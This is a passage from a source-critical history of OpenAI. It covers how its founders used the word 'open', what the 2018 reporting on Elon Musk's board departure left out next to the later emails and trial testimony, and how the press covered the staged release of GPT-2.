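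Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised the blogger's argument without disputing it: if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for now, and possibly in the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

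OpenAI published the email in its March 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The main text of the post cuts the quotation off with an ellipsis just before the remark about recruitment. Fortune ended the quotation at the same place the next day. VentureBeat printed the remark in full and put the meaning of "open" first in a list of five revealing details from the emails. Gizmodo presented the email as revealing that "open" had "never meant open-sourced at all".

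This definition of "open" had already been reported when the press presented it as a discovery in 2024. Sutskever had given the same definition on Reddit in the same month, including the phrase "the fruits of AI", and Futurism had reprinted it. Karpathy had told an interviewer before Christmas that OpenAI need not share everything, and both statements could be found with a search engine in 2024.

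The remark about recruitment was only partly new. Cade Metz had raised the suspicion that openness served recruitment in launch week, and the email added evidence from the research director himself. In public, Brockman had explained openness by the good it did in the world. Readers in 2016 had no way to consider that a policy adopted to recruit staff would lose part of its purpose once the laboratory was fully staffed.

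The email also shows how settled the plan was. On Reddit, Sutskever described a single hypothetical discovery and promised to think carefully about it. He told Musk about a general policy of sharing less as the research succeeded, whether or not any particular result was dangerous. Someone who read only the Reddit answer would have expected OpenAI to make occasional exceptions to its openness, when Sutskever expected that openness to end.

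Brockman's private position was closer to his public one. In March 2016 he sent Musk two answers he proposed to give a Wired fact checker. In one, he wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, because it could be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. Musk replied, "Sounds good". The founders were probably not trying to hide the limit, since Brockman drafted this answer for a magazine. Musk's "Yup" is a single word sent in haste, but this exchange makes it better evidence that he knew about the limit.

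Gizmodo's word "never" changes the meaning of the email. Sutskever had called sharing everything the right strategy for the present, so he evidently meant to do it, and Altman had used the words "open source" in the week of the launch. The article also described early open-sourcing as "just a recruiting tactic", but Gizmodo added the word "just". Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for sharing but didn't say it was the only one.

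### Were readers misled?

The most damaging evidence against OpenAI is an earlier email from Altman. On 20 November 2015, he told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Three weeks later, he assured Levy that any of the work would be available to everyone. In their published exchanges, he did not mention that he had already proposed a way to withhold some of it. The Slate Star Codex author would soon be hoping for a process of this kind.

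Readers took the broad promise seriously. Durusau thought the name a good one, "given the planned transparency of the project". The Slate Star Codex post, which drew almost 800 comments, based its whole argument on the assumption that OpenAI would open-source its most powerful systems. On this reading, the founders gained goodwill from an unqualified promise of openness that they privately planned to limit.

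Merchant argues that "open" can be considered a marketing term from the outset. He also finds it remarkable, in hindsight, how little anyone questioned the founders' motives at the time. He is mistaken about this, since Wired, the Wall Street Journal and Stratechery all questioned them within days.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that three founding researchers described the limits publicly within about a month of the launch, under their own names and in answer to direct questions. Two of them said plainly that the name did not mean what people assumed. OpenAI later repeated the point on its website and in the Charter. An organisation trying to deceive people about its openness would not have let Karpathy call its name a misnomer within two weeks of the launch.

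In its public statements, OpenAI distinguished sharply between withholding research because it was dangerous and withholding it because secrecy was profitable.

| Statement | Withholding for safety | Withholding for commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, December 2015 | Possible, as publishing is only "encouraged" | Not mentioned |
| Altman to Levy, December 2015 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
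| Karpathy to Singularity Hub, December 2015 | Possible, after discussion | Not mentioned |
| Brockman on Reddit, January 2016 | Possible, as safety comes first | Very rare exceptions for a partner company |
| Mission page, undated | Expected, under formal processes | Ruled out |
| Charter, April 2018 | Expected to increase | Not mentioned |

On safety, the wording mostly supports OpenAI. The announcement hedged every important point, with "encouraged", "if any" and, originally, "safely". Altman's interview with Levy is the exception, because "any of the work that we do" did not exclude dangerous work. It gave a false picture to anyone who read only Levy's article. Musk's claim that OpenAI "was created as an open source" (Fortune, 2023) overstates the announcement but is close to what Altman told Levy with Musk in the conversation.

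The limits OpenAI publicly placed on openness do almost nothing to justify commercial secrecy. Brockman allowed rare exceptions for the sake of some wider benefit, and the mission page ruled out private benefit as a reason for secrecy. No public statement in the table suggested that OpenAI would routinely withhold its methods to stay ahead of competitors.

Sutskever was answering an argument about safety in his email, and the only interest of OpenAI's own that he mentioned was recruitment. In his lawsuit, as quoted by Fortune, Musk complained that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. The email is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI broke a promise to open-source AGI, but it proves very little against the charge that the company closed its research for Microsoft's profit.

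### How far to trust an interview

The founders described the same policy differently within a few weeks, so it matters which answers to believe. Karpathy's is unusually good evidence of what he thought, because saying that the name was misleading did not help OpenAI compete for researchers who cared about publishing. Altman's promise to Levy appealed to almost everyone who heard it, so he had a reason to make it whether or not he had thought it through.

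The setting also matters. Levy interviewed two co-chairs who had other companies to run. He asked them about a machine that nobody knew how to build, so it was easy for them to be generous with it. The cautious answers came on Reddit, where people questioned the staff who were closest to the work and would decide what to publish. Those staff answered in writing, with colleagues beside them.

Interviews given years later can also be incomplete. In 2025 Ben Thompson asked Altman why OpenAI had been a nonprofit. "Like the plan was to put out research papers", Altman replied in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, adding that there had been no product and no plan for one. His answer plausibly explains the lack of a business model, but it leaves out the code, the patents and the open-source superintelligence that OpenAI had promised. He had been more critical of the company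 on Reddit a few weeks earlier, when, according to Fortune (2025), he conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy.

Altman had already described his intentions in an email to Musk in June 2015, before OpenAI had a name or staff. He wrote that the founders would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". The email was also a pitch, since Altman was trying to win a partner. But it fits the bylaw he proposed that November and the answers his researchers gave after the launch, while his promise to Levy fits neither.

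## News taken from company statements: Elon Musk's departure in 2018

OpenAI announced Elon Musk's departure from its board in two sentences of *OpenAI supporters* (OpenAI, 2018), a post about new donors published on 20 February. The first paragraph mostly lists names, including the video-game developer Gabe Newell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI then said that Musk would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". It said that, as Tesla became more focused on AI, the move would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon".

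Taken literally, the second sentence describes a benefit of Musk's leaving. OpenAI did not write that this was his reason, and it called the conflict both "potential" and "future". Most reporters still took the sentence as his reason, and OpenAI surely expected them to.

### One source, several stories

Huddleston (2018), in Fortune's *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, wrote the next day that Musk was leaving "due to potential conflicts with his ongoing work at Tesla". He also repeated the mistaken launch-week claim that OpenAI had started with over $1 billion in donations. The BBC's *Elon Musk quits AI ethics research group* attributed the explanation to OpenAI's post, but it too presented the conflict as the reason for the decision. Space.com's *Why Elon Musk Is Stepping Down from AI Safety Group He Co-Founded* also relied on the post and described the departure as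 "likely" the result of Tesla's move into AI.

Two writers were less satisfied with the company's explanation. VICE's *Elon Musk Steps Down From Open Source AI Group* ends by saying it was unclear why Musk foresaw a conflict in 2018 and not two years earlier. This was a good question, since Tesla was already working on self-driving cars when Musk helped found OpenAI, but the story doesn't answer it.

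Fred Lambert tried to explain the conflict in Electrek's *Elon Musk leaves Open AI's board due to potential conflict*. He doubted that anyone was worried about Tesla profiting from inside information, because OpenAI's work was open-source. He thought recruitment was a more likely problem. Tesla had hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI in 2017, and a board member who knew the best researchers might be tempted to hire more. Lambert presented this as his opinion, under the label "Electrek's Take".

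Only one of the four stories by Fortune, the BBC, VICE and Electrek gave a second reason for Musk's departure, and none cited a second source. No reporter printed a new comment from Musk, Altman or anyone else at OpenAI about the departure. Tech Monitor did tell its readers that "little more was said" about the decision.

### Musk mentions a disagreement

A year later, just after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Musk gave more reasons for leaving on Twitter and said he had not "been involved closely" with the organisation for more than a year. Gismatullin (2019), in *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX*, reported for Bloomberg that Musk had left over disagreements about OpenAI's development, and that he also had "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" to deal with at his companies. Musk himself wrote that he had not agreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted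 to do. He also wrote that Tesla had been competing with OpenAI for some of the same people, a remark the story left out.

Bloomberg put the new information, Musk's disagreement with the team, in the first sentence of its five-sentence story but not in the headline. The story doesn't say what the disagreement was about. It could have been about research priorities, safety, money or something else. Still, from February 2019, anyone writing about Musk's exit could have cited Musk himself as the source for the disagreement.

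### Semafor's eight sources

Semafor published Reed Albergotti's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* in 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. It reported that Musk had told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and had proposed to take control and run it himself. Altman, Brockman and others refused, and Musk left. Albergotti had spoken to eight unnamed people familiar with the events. OpenAI declined to comment and Musk didn't respond.

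Albergotti wrote that there was "some truth" in the rivalry between Tesla and OpenAI, and cited Karpathy's move. But few people at OpenAI believed that this was why Musk was leaving, and many were unimpressed by his farewell speech, which was mainly about the conflict of interest.

Emails released since then confirm the bid for control but date it to September 2017, when Musk sought control of a proposed company. By early 2018 he was arguing that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla instead, and Semafor merged the two episodes into one. Its sources also gave the same inflated figure for his donations, $100 million, as his tweet that month, and wrongly said that the donations stopped only after he left. After five years, the sources might easily have confused the order of events while being right that the quarrel happened.

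This report provided the most important new evidence about Musk's exit before the lawsuits. Press coverage in 2018 and 2019 had not mentioned any attempt by Musk to take over OpenAI.

### Why both sides wanted a company

The founders' emails from the summer of 2017 are mostly about computers. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that researchers had learned to run one large experiment across hundreds of chips, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times bigger. A month later he asked to increase the number of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI programs, from 600 to 5,000. That would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He thought someone could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

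OpenAI could perhaps have raised $18 million from donors, but the argument for forming a company rested on Sutskever's forecast that the bill would grow exponentially every year.

Musk accepted it. On 13 July Brockman described a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who also worked for Musk and carried messages between them. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The wording is Brockman's paraphrase, but he wrote it the same day to someone who could check it with Musk. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans, commenting, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit working on research and hardware from 2018, and Musk said he had "a tentative game plan". On 11 August, when OpenAI's program beat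 leading professionals at Dota 2, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

OpenAI published these messages in December 2024, and they are strong evidence that Musk did not oppose a for-profit company in 2017. In September of that year he had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register one. It was a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The founders usually called it a "b-corp".

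Notes from a call that month show what Musk had in mind. His lawyers quoted them in a court filing to argue that he had insisted OpenAI *remain* "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed a longer extract, in which Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a company. The filing therefore presented his plan to change OpenAI's structure as an appeal to keep it as it was. But Musk also told the others on the call that they must not "lose moral high ground" and that the nonprofit should still exist in some form, so OpenAI's version can make him sound more commercial than he was.

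### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted most of the shares. On 4 September Zilis texted Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" per cent. He was by far the largest donor and, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), thought his stake should reflect that.

Musk set out his terms for the board in an email to Sutskever in the early hours of 13 September. His investment would entitle him to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. New investors and independent members would bring the total to 12 or, more probably, 16. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On a board of 16, his four directors would give him a quarter of the votes, which he described as the least he was comfortable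 with.

OpenAI's summary of the email quotes the words about initial control and stops before "but this will change quickly". The complete email, which is further down the page, supports what Musk told the jury in 2026. According to Bloomberg, he testified that he had expected other investors to dilute his majority over time.

The email also gives reason to doubt that this would have happened. Musk proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so his four appointees could have blocked every newcomer for as long as he liked. The three founders could have done the same, but a stalemate would have left Musk with his majority. He may well have meant to share control, but his rules would have let him decide when to do so.

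Some of the more colourful claims come from witnesses' memories. Brockman testified that a meeting in August 2017 began warmly, since Musk had recently given Teslas to several employees and Sutskever had brought him a painting of one. According to Brockman, Musk then heard an equity proposal he disliked, said "I decline", picked up the painting and left, warning that he would withhold money until they settled the matter. In the same testimony, reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*, Brockman said Musk wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Altman told jurors that Musk also wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both witnesses were defendants. Their accounts are consistent with the emails about control, but neither Mars nor Musk's children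 appear as part of the terms in the emails OpenAI has published.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by him and Brockman. They wrote that they had been about to commit to the deal when they realised they had made a mistake. They had held back their concerns because they feared losing both men as partners.

They objected to Musk's terms mainly because the terms gave him a route to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They worried that he would change his mind as the technology came closer. He had argued that their freedom to resign would keep him in check, and they answered that the company would matter far more than any one person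 in it once it was near AGI. The founders had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that it made no sense to design a company in which Musk could create one.

They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, noted that his stated reasons had changed, and asked how AGI related to his political goals. OpenAI's timeline of the dispute includes Musk's demand to be chief executive but not Altman's interest in the same post.

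Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would no longer fund it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

At the trial Musk called this exchange the final straw. He said the others "had gone back on what they had agreed" and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as many shares as possible. "Honest Thoughts" partly supports him. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had raised their objections very late and that the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" had influenced their decisions. But they gave that prospect as the reason they had neglected the question of control, and in the same email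 they offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep Musk. The documents better support OpenAI's account, that the deal collapsed because two founders would not accept Musk's power over the company.

### Tesla as the alternative

The talks ended there, but Musk stayed for another five months. In October, according to OpenAI, Zilis passed on his conditions for supporting the nonprofit: two more board seats, and promises from Brockman and Sutskever to stay for a set period and not to recruit its staff if they left. Zilis confirmed in court that they never agreed. OpenAI also says that Musk soon called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident, because it could never have raised enough money, and that he began to press for a merger with Tesla.

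According to Brockman's notes of a meeting in November, Musk complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash, and that other people named on OpenAI's website "haven't contributed". He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" if OpenAI asked for $10 billion, but encouraged the others to try.

In January they considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Musk rejected the idea in an email on 31 January and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He named two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, "perhaps both simultaneously", though in its heading above the email, OpenAI claims he said it would fail "unless we merged into Tesla". But a few days later he forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and commented that Tesla was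 "the only path" with any hope of rivalling Google.

Musk's email of 31 January bears most directly on his departure. He wrote that he was "not happy with how things have been managed" and that, unless things were fixed, his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would "publicly reduce" his association. Three weeks later OpenAI published its post about donors.

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers found their best material in Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017. They quoted short passages in a filing, and OpenAI responded in January 2026 by publishing much longer excerpts.

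| Brockman's words | Musk's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | The other founders had secret plans for a company | Musk and his staff knew of this preference, and a well-funded nonprofit would also have been acceptable |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | Brockman was worried about hiding the plans | He was refusing to make a promise he might break |
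| "we weren't honest with him in the end" | He admitted deceiving Musk | He feared being dishonest if they accepted Musk's terms and formed a company later |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | He knew that converting without Musk was wrong | They considered removing Musk and decided against it |

The second passage favours OpenAI. Brockman next writes that if they were running a b-corp three months after claiming to be committed, "then it was a lie". A man planning to lie would have less reason to worry about the wording. In PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, Rich Stanton reads the same lines as a confession and reluctantly concludes that Musk has a point.

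He has a stronger case with the third. Brockman was imagining a "very nasty fight" over a conversion, after which Musk would "correctly" say that they had hidden "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". This was a prediction, so it doesn't prove that anyone had lied by 6 November. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the preference "was not a secret", because Musk's complaint could not have been correct if he had known what they wanted.

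Fortune (2026) places the passage after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. In the text OpenAI published, it comes before the notes of the November meeting with Musk, which fits the reading that Brockman was looking ahead. Fortune dates another much-quoted line, "what will take me to $1B?", to September 2017, while PC Gamer dates it to August and places it in a document with no named author. The writer also weighs the risk that "rejecting Elon" might mean losing Altman, so the line probably predates "Honest Thoughts". If Brockman wrote it, he was thinking about a personal fortune while negotiating, much as he and Sutskever soon admitted.

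The founders' statements to Musk matter more than Brockman's notes to himself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge, in refusing to dismiss the fraud claims before trial, compared Brockman's November note with an email from that September in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". On 31 January 2018 Brockman himself wrote to Musk that to keep the moral high ground they should "try our best to remain a non-profit". OpenAI's 2026 post omitted that sentence but quoted another from the same email, about Altman's work on a new way to raise funds.

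Brockman testified that he had never committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026). Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, conceded in court that she knew of no such commitment (Local News Matters, 2026). On 11 February 2018, she had told Musk that OpenAI's leaders were still deciding whether to raise money through donations, a sale of shares or a private sale of tokens.

Musk therefore left the board knowing that a company was possible, but he may not have known how much Brockman and Sutskever wanted one. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not decide whether they had deceived him.

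### Was the first explanation false?

The conflict with Tesla was real, and Lambert's guess about recruitment was a good one. OpenAI later said that Musk asked it in early 2017 to send a team to help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that Karpathy's work there led Tesla to hire him. Lawyers at the trial produced an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with approaches to OpenAI's staff. They also questioned Zilis about messages in which Musk considered hiring several OpenAI employees for Tesla.

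Musk's conflict of interest was also about to get worse. OpenAI recalls that in his farewell talk on 20 February, he told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. The people who wrote the announcement had been discussing for months whether he would build a rival AGI laboratory there, though its readers naturally thought of self-driving cars. A director who plans a rival does have a conflict of interest.

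But this conflict of interest had existed for at least a year without causing Musk to leave the board. In the weeks before he left, he complained about money, management and Google's lead. The company's statement gave one real reason for his departure but omitted the quarrel, which was probably the bigger reason. By 2019 Musk was citing both.

The assurance that he would "continue to donate" was more misleading. Musk had written in September that he would stop funding OpenAI, and his quarterly payments had already ended. He kept paying the rent, so the assurance was not strictly false, and it would have been awkward to mention the lost funding in a post welcoming donors. Huddleston and the BBC both repeated the assurance, and readers had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had lost its main source of cash.

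OpenAI's later explanation also leaves things out. In December 2024 it wrote that Musk "walked away" when he didn't get majority equity and full control, omitting the five months of argument between then and his departure. In a March 2024 post, it wrote that he said as he left that its chance of success was zero. He may have said so aloud, but his email putting the chance at "0%. Not 1%" dates from December 2018, ten months after he left, and the estimate applied only if OpenAI made no dramatic change in its execution and resources.

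Journalists have relied on both versions. When Musk first sued in 2024, a year after Semafor's scoop, GZERO Media still wrote that he had resigned "citing conflicts of interest" with Tesla. Fortune (2025) stated without attribution that the others had rejected his offer to take over OpenAI or merge it with Tesla because they "didn't want anyone to have that much control". The emails support much of that sentence, but it also closely matches what one party to a lawsuit was saying about the other.

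### What a company statement can show

The February 2018 reports are reliable on what OpenAI announced: the date, the new donors and Musk's promised role as an adviser. They are also good evidence that OpenAI wanted his departure to look friendly. Many outlets gave the same reason for it, but that doesn't confirm the reason, because they all took it from one sentence in OpenAI's announcement.

A reporter could not have obtained the emails that week, but could have asked Musk when he had last given money and how much he would give next, or asked OpenAI why it was "broadening our base of funders", as it said in the post that announced his exit. The post ended with a list of the four remaining directors, three of whom, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, had been in the negotiations.

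## Technology reporting on GPT-2 and GPT-3

A year after Musk left the board, OpenAI made headlines with GPT-2, a language model it declined to publish in full. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, but the model could continue a given opening for a page or more. In the best-known sample, OpenAI's researchers typed two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued with a news story featuring an invented biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez.

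OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. Researchers measure a language model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for producing text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. The weights are the trained values of the parameters, and no one can run the model without them. OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months.

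| Month (2019) | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The last release came on 5 November.

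In February, OpenAI did not describe this schedule and promised only to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months". It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the post. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) accurately reported that OpenAI had "revised its stance". By November, however, OpenAI was writing of "our original staged release plan". The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) said the same day that the company had chosen in February to release the model in four parts.

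This account recasts the February decision, a change that took nine months and was not influenced by ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff may have intended a staged release from the start, but critics in February were responding to a refusal with no end date, which is harder to defend than a delay.

### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI said it withheld the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". In its blog post, it listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and spam as possible misuses, but did not use the word "dangerous". It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

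The next day Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, wrote in The Independent that the software was "too dangerous to make public, its creators say". He quoted OpenAI several times, but none of the quotations contains the phrase. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, whose full headline ends "That's Too Dangerous to Release", also attributed the judgement to OpenAI without quoting anyone there who had made it. Other reporters did not use the phrase. Kahn's (2019) Bloomberg story was headlined *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, and the launch-day story in MIT Technology Review was *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019).

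The Next Web explained soon afterwards how the headlines had come about. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo, giving the same reason as in the post. Its representatives later said they were unsure whether the model was safe and were worried about text generators in general, but had not meant that this model was known to be dangerous. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for some of the confusion, because half of the email was about one program and half was about the ethics of releasing any such program.

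OpenAI withheld the software because people might misuse it, so the phrase had some basis. But the headlines left out OpenAI's uncertainty and presented the danger as immediate. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and a former Bloomberg reporter, told MIT Technology Review on launch day that the technology could serve propagandists once it matured, which he expected to take "one or two years". In the same interview he said that testers had "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily", and a reporter who heard only that remark could have written the alarming headline in good faith.

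Gizmodo's report that the results had "freaked the researchers out" has since found support in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis. Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI, given the pseudonym Cameron, who recalled generating fake news about Theresa May on a laptop in an airport around the turn of the year and posting samples for colleagues. "I think that got people to freak out a lot more", Cameron said. Gizmodo's claim that OpenAI would also "pump the brakes on the research" is unsupported, since OpenAI had restricted only what it published.

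By November, some outlets were attributing the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI, an error that began in the first two days of coverage. Futurism linked to a headline in The Verge about the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share". The Next Web used the phrase in its own headline, though its writer had argued after the launch that it was untrue. Gizmodo quoted the researcher Delip Rao, who complained that "The words 'too dangerous' were casually thrown out" without much thought or experiment and faulted OpenAI for not proving the danger.

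### The researchers' quarrel

Much of the hostility was about publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had tried the large model before its release while no researchers he knew of had. MIT Technology Review confirmed the claim about journalists, since OpenAI had let the magazine's reporter test the program. OpenAI's post thanks several outside academics for comments on a draft, but not for testing the model.

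The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in a post that Zeus News carried, found it plausible that the fake articles had worried OpenAI's staff. He had considered such text a risk himself since 2015, when he trained a program to imitate the style of individual product reviewers. But he also thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to win attention for immature work, and had probably orchestrated the coverage. His main objection was that GPT-2 was "straight down the middle" of current research. He asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding it if dozens of laboratories could produce the same thing within a month or two.

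A reader pointed out to Lipton in the comments that OpenAI had admitted in its post that others could reproduce the work, and had said it wanted to give researchers more time to discuss the implications. Lipton replied that trying to address a problem is not the same as convincingly answering it, and that a publicity stunt was a bad way to start a serious discussion.

GPT-2's novelty mattered to both arguments, because withholding an ordinary model would protect nobody. One researcher noted on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 and joked, "So it's dangerous now". The test measures perplexity, roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored 17.48, against the previous 18.3. The joke depended on the choice of test, because OpenAI reported a much larger improvement on LAMBADA, from 99 to 8.6. LAMBADA requires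 a program to guess the last word of a passage from its wider context. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), was shocked by the unicorn story and remembered searching a dialogue program's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

Shevlane best explains why the argument turned bitter. A laboratory that calls its model risky also implies that the model can do something new. University researchers already resented the credit that well-publicised industry laboratories received, so they took a warning about misuse as a boast.

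Others objected to the secrecy itself. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, opened *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* by announcing the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that public awareness offers no protection against the first kind but makes people harder to fool with the second, so OpenAI should have made GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy the secrecy. He was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date.

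Zhang argued in part that the samples were incoherent, noting that the unicorns have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. But he had linked to the wrong set of raw outputs. After Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, told him so, Zhang added a correction conceding that the raw samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones.

The Gradient also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that the Photoshop comparison was weak because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The EFF, a digital-rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

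By August some researchers had taken a position between the two camps. Chip Huyen of the chip maker Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the delay had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that included OpenAI, called the delay "a useful experiment". Vanya Cohen, who had just helped to copy the model, said that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

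### Copies

The delay could work only if nobody else released an equivalent model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him free. Clark called him the next day and described how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy was only partly persuaded. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher argued that it was more important for laboratories to feel free to be cautious before they built a model that could do more harm. Leahy immediately decided not to release his model, which turned out to be less capable than he had thought.

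Cohen and another recent Brown University student, Aaron Gokaslan, published a copy of the full-size model in August. Researchers at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model of their own in September. But the startups Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the danger was overstated. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by four to seven months, and calls it a partial success.

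### What OpenAI said it had learned

OpenAI reported in August that more than five groups had told it they had successfully copied GPT-2. It also cited a survey by Cornell University researchers in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it "more cautious about releasing language models".

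With the final release in November, OpenAI listed five findings:

- People found GPT-2's text convincing. In another Cornell survey the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 of the version already public.
- Extremists could adapt it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained versions to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
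- Detecting its writing was difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".
- Researchers needed common standards for studying bias in such models.

The findings support the release less clearly than OpenAI's tone suggests. In August, OpenAI had written that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, and in November it conceded that 95 per cent was not enough for a detector used alone. The lack of misuse was reassuring only about the smaller versions that OpenAI had already made public. The small gain in credibility was a better reason for the release, because it meant that the final version added little to what anyone could already download.

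The list omits the copies, and OpenAI mentioned the larger models others had released since August only to say that it had continued with its plan anyway. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. This is new evidence about OpenAI's reasoning, but MIT Technology Review had already reported in August that critics thought the copies had made withholding the model pointless.

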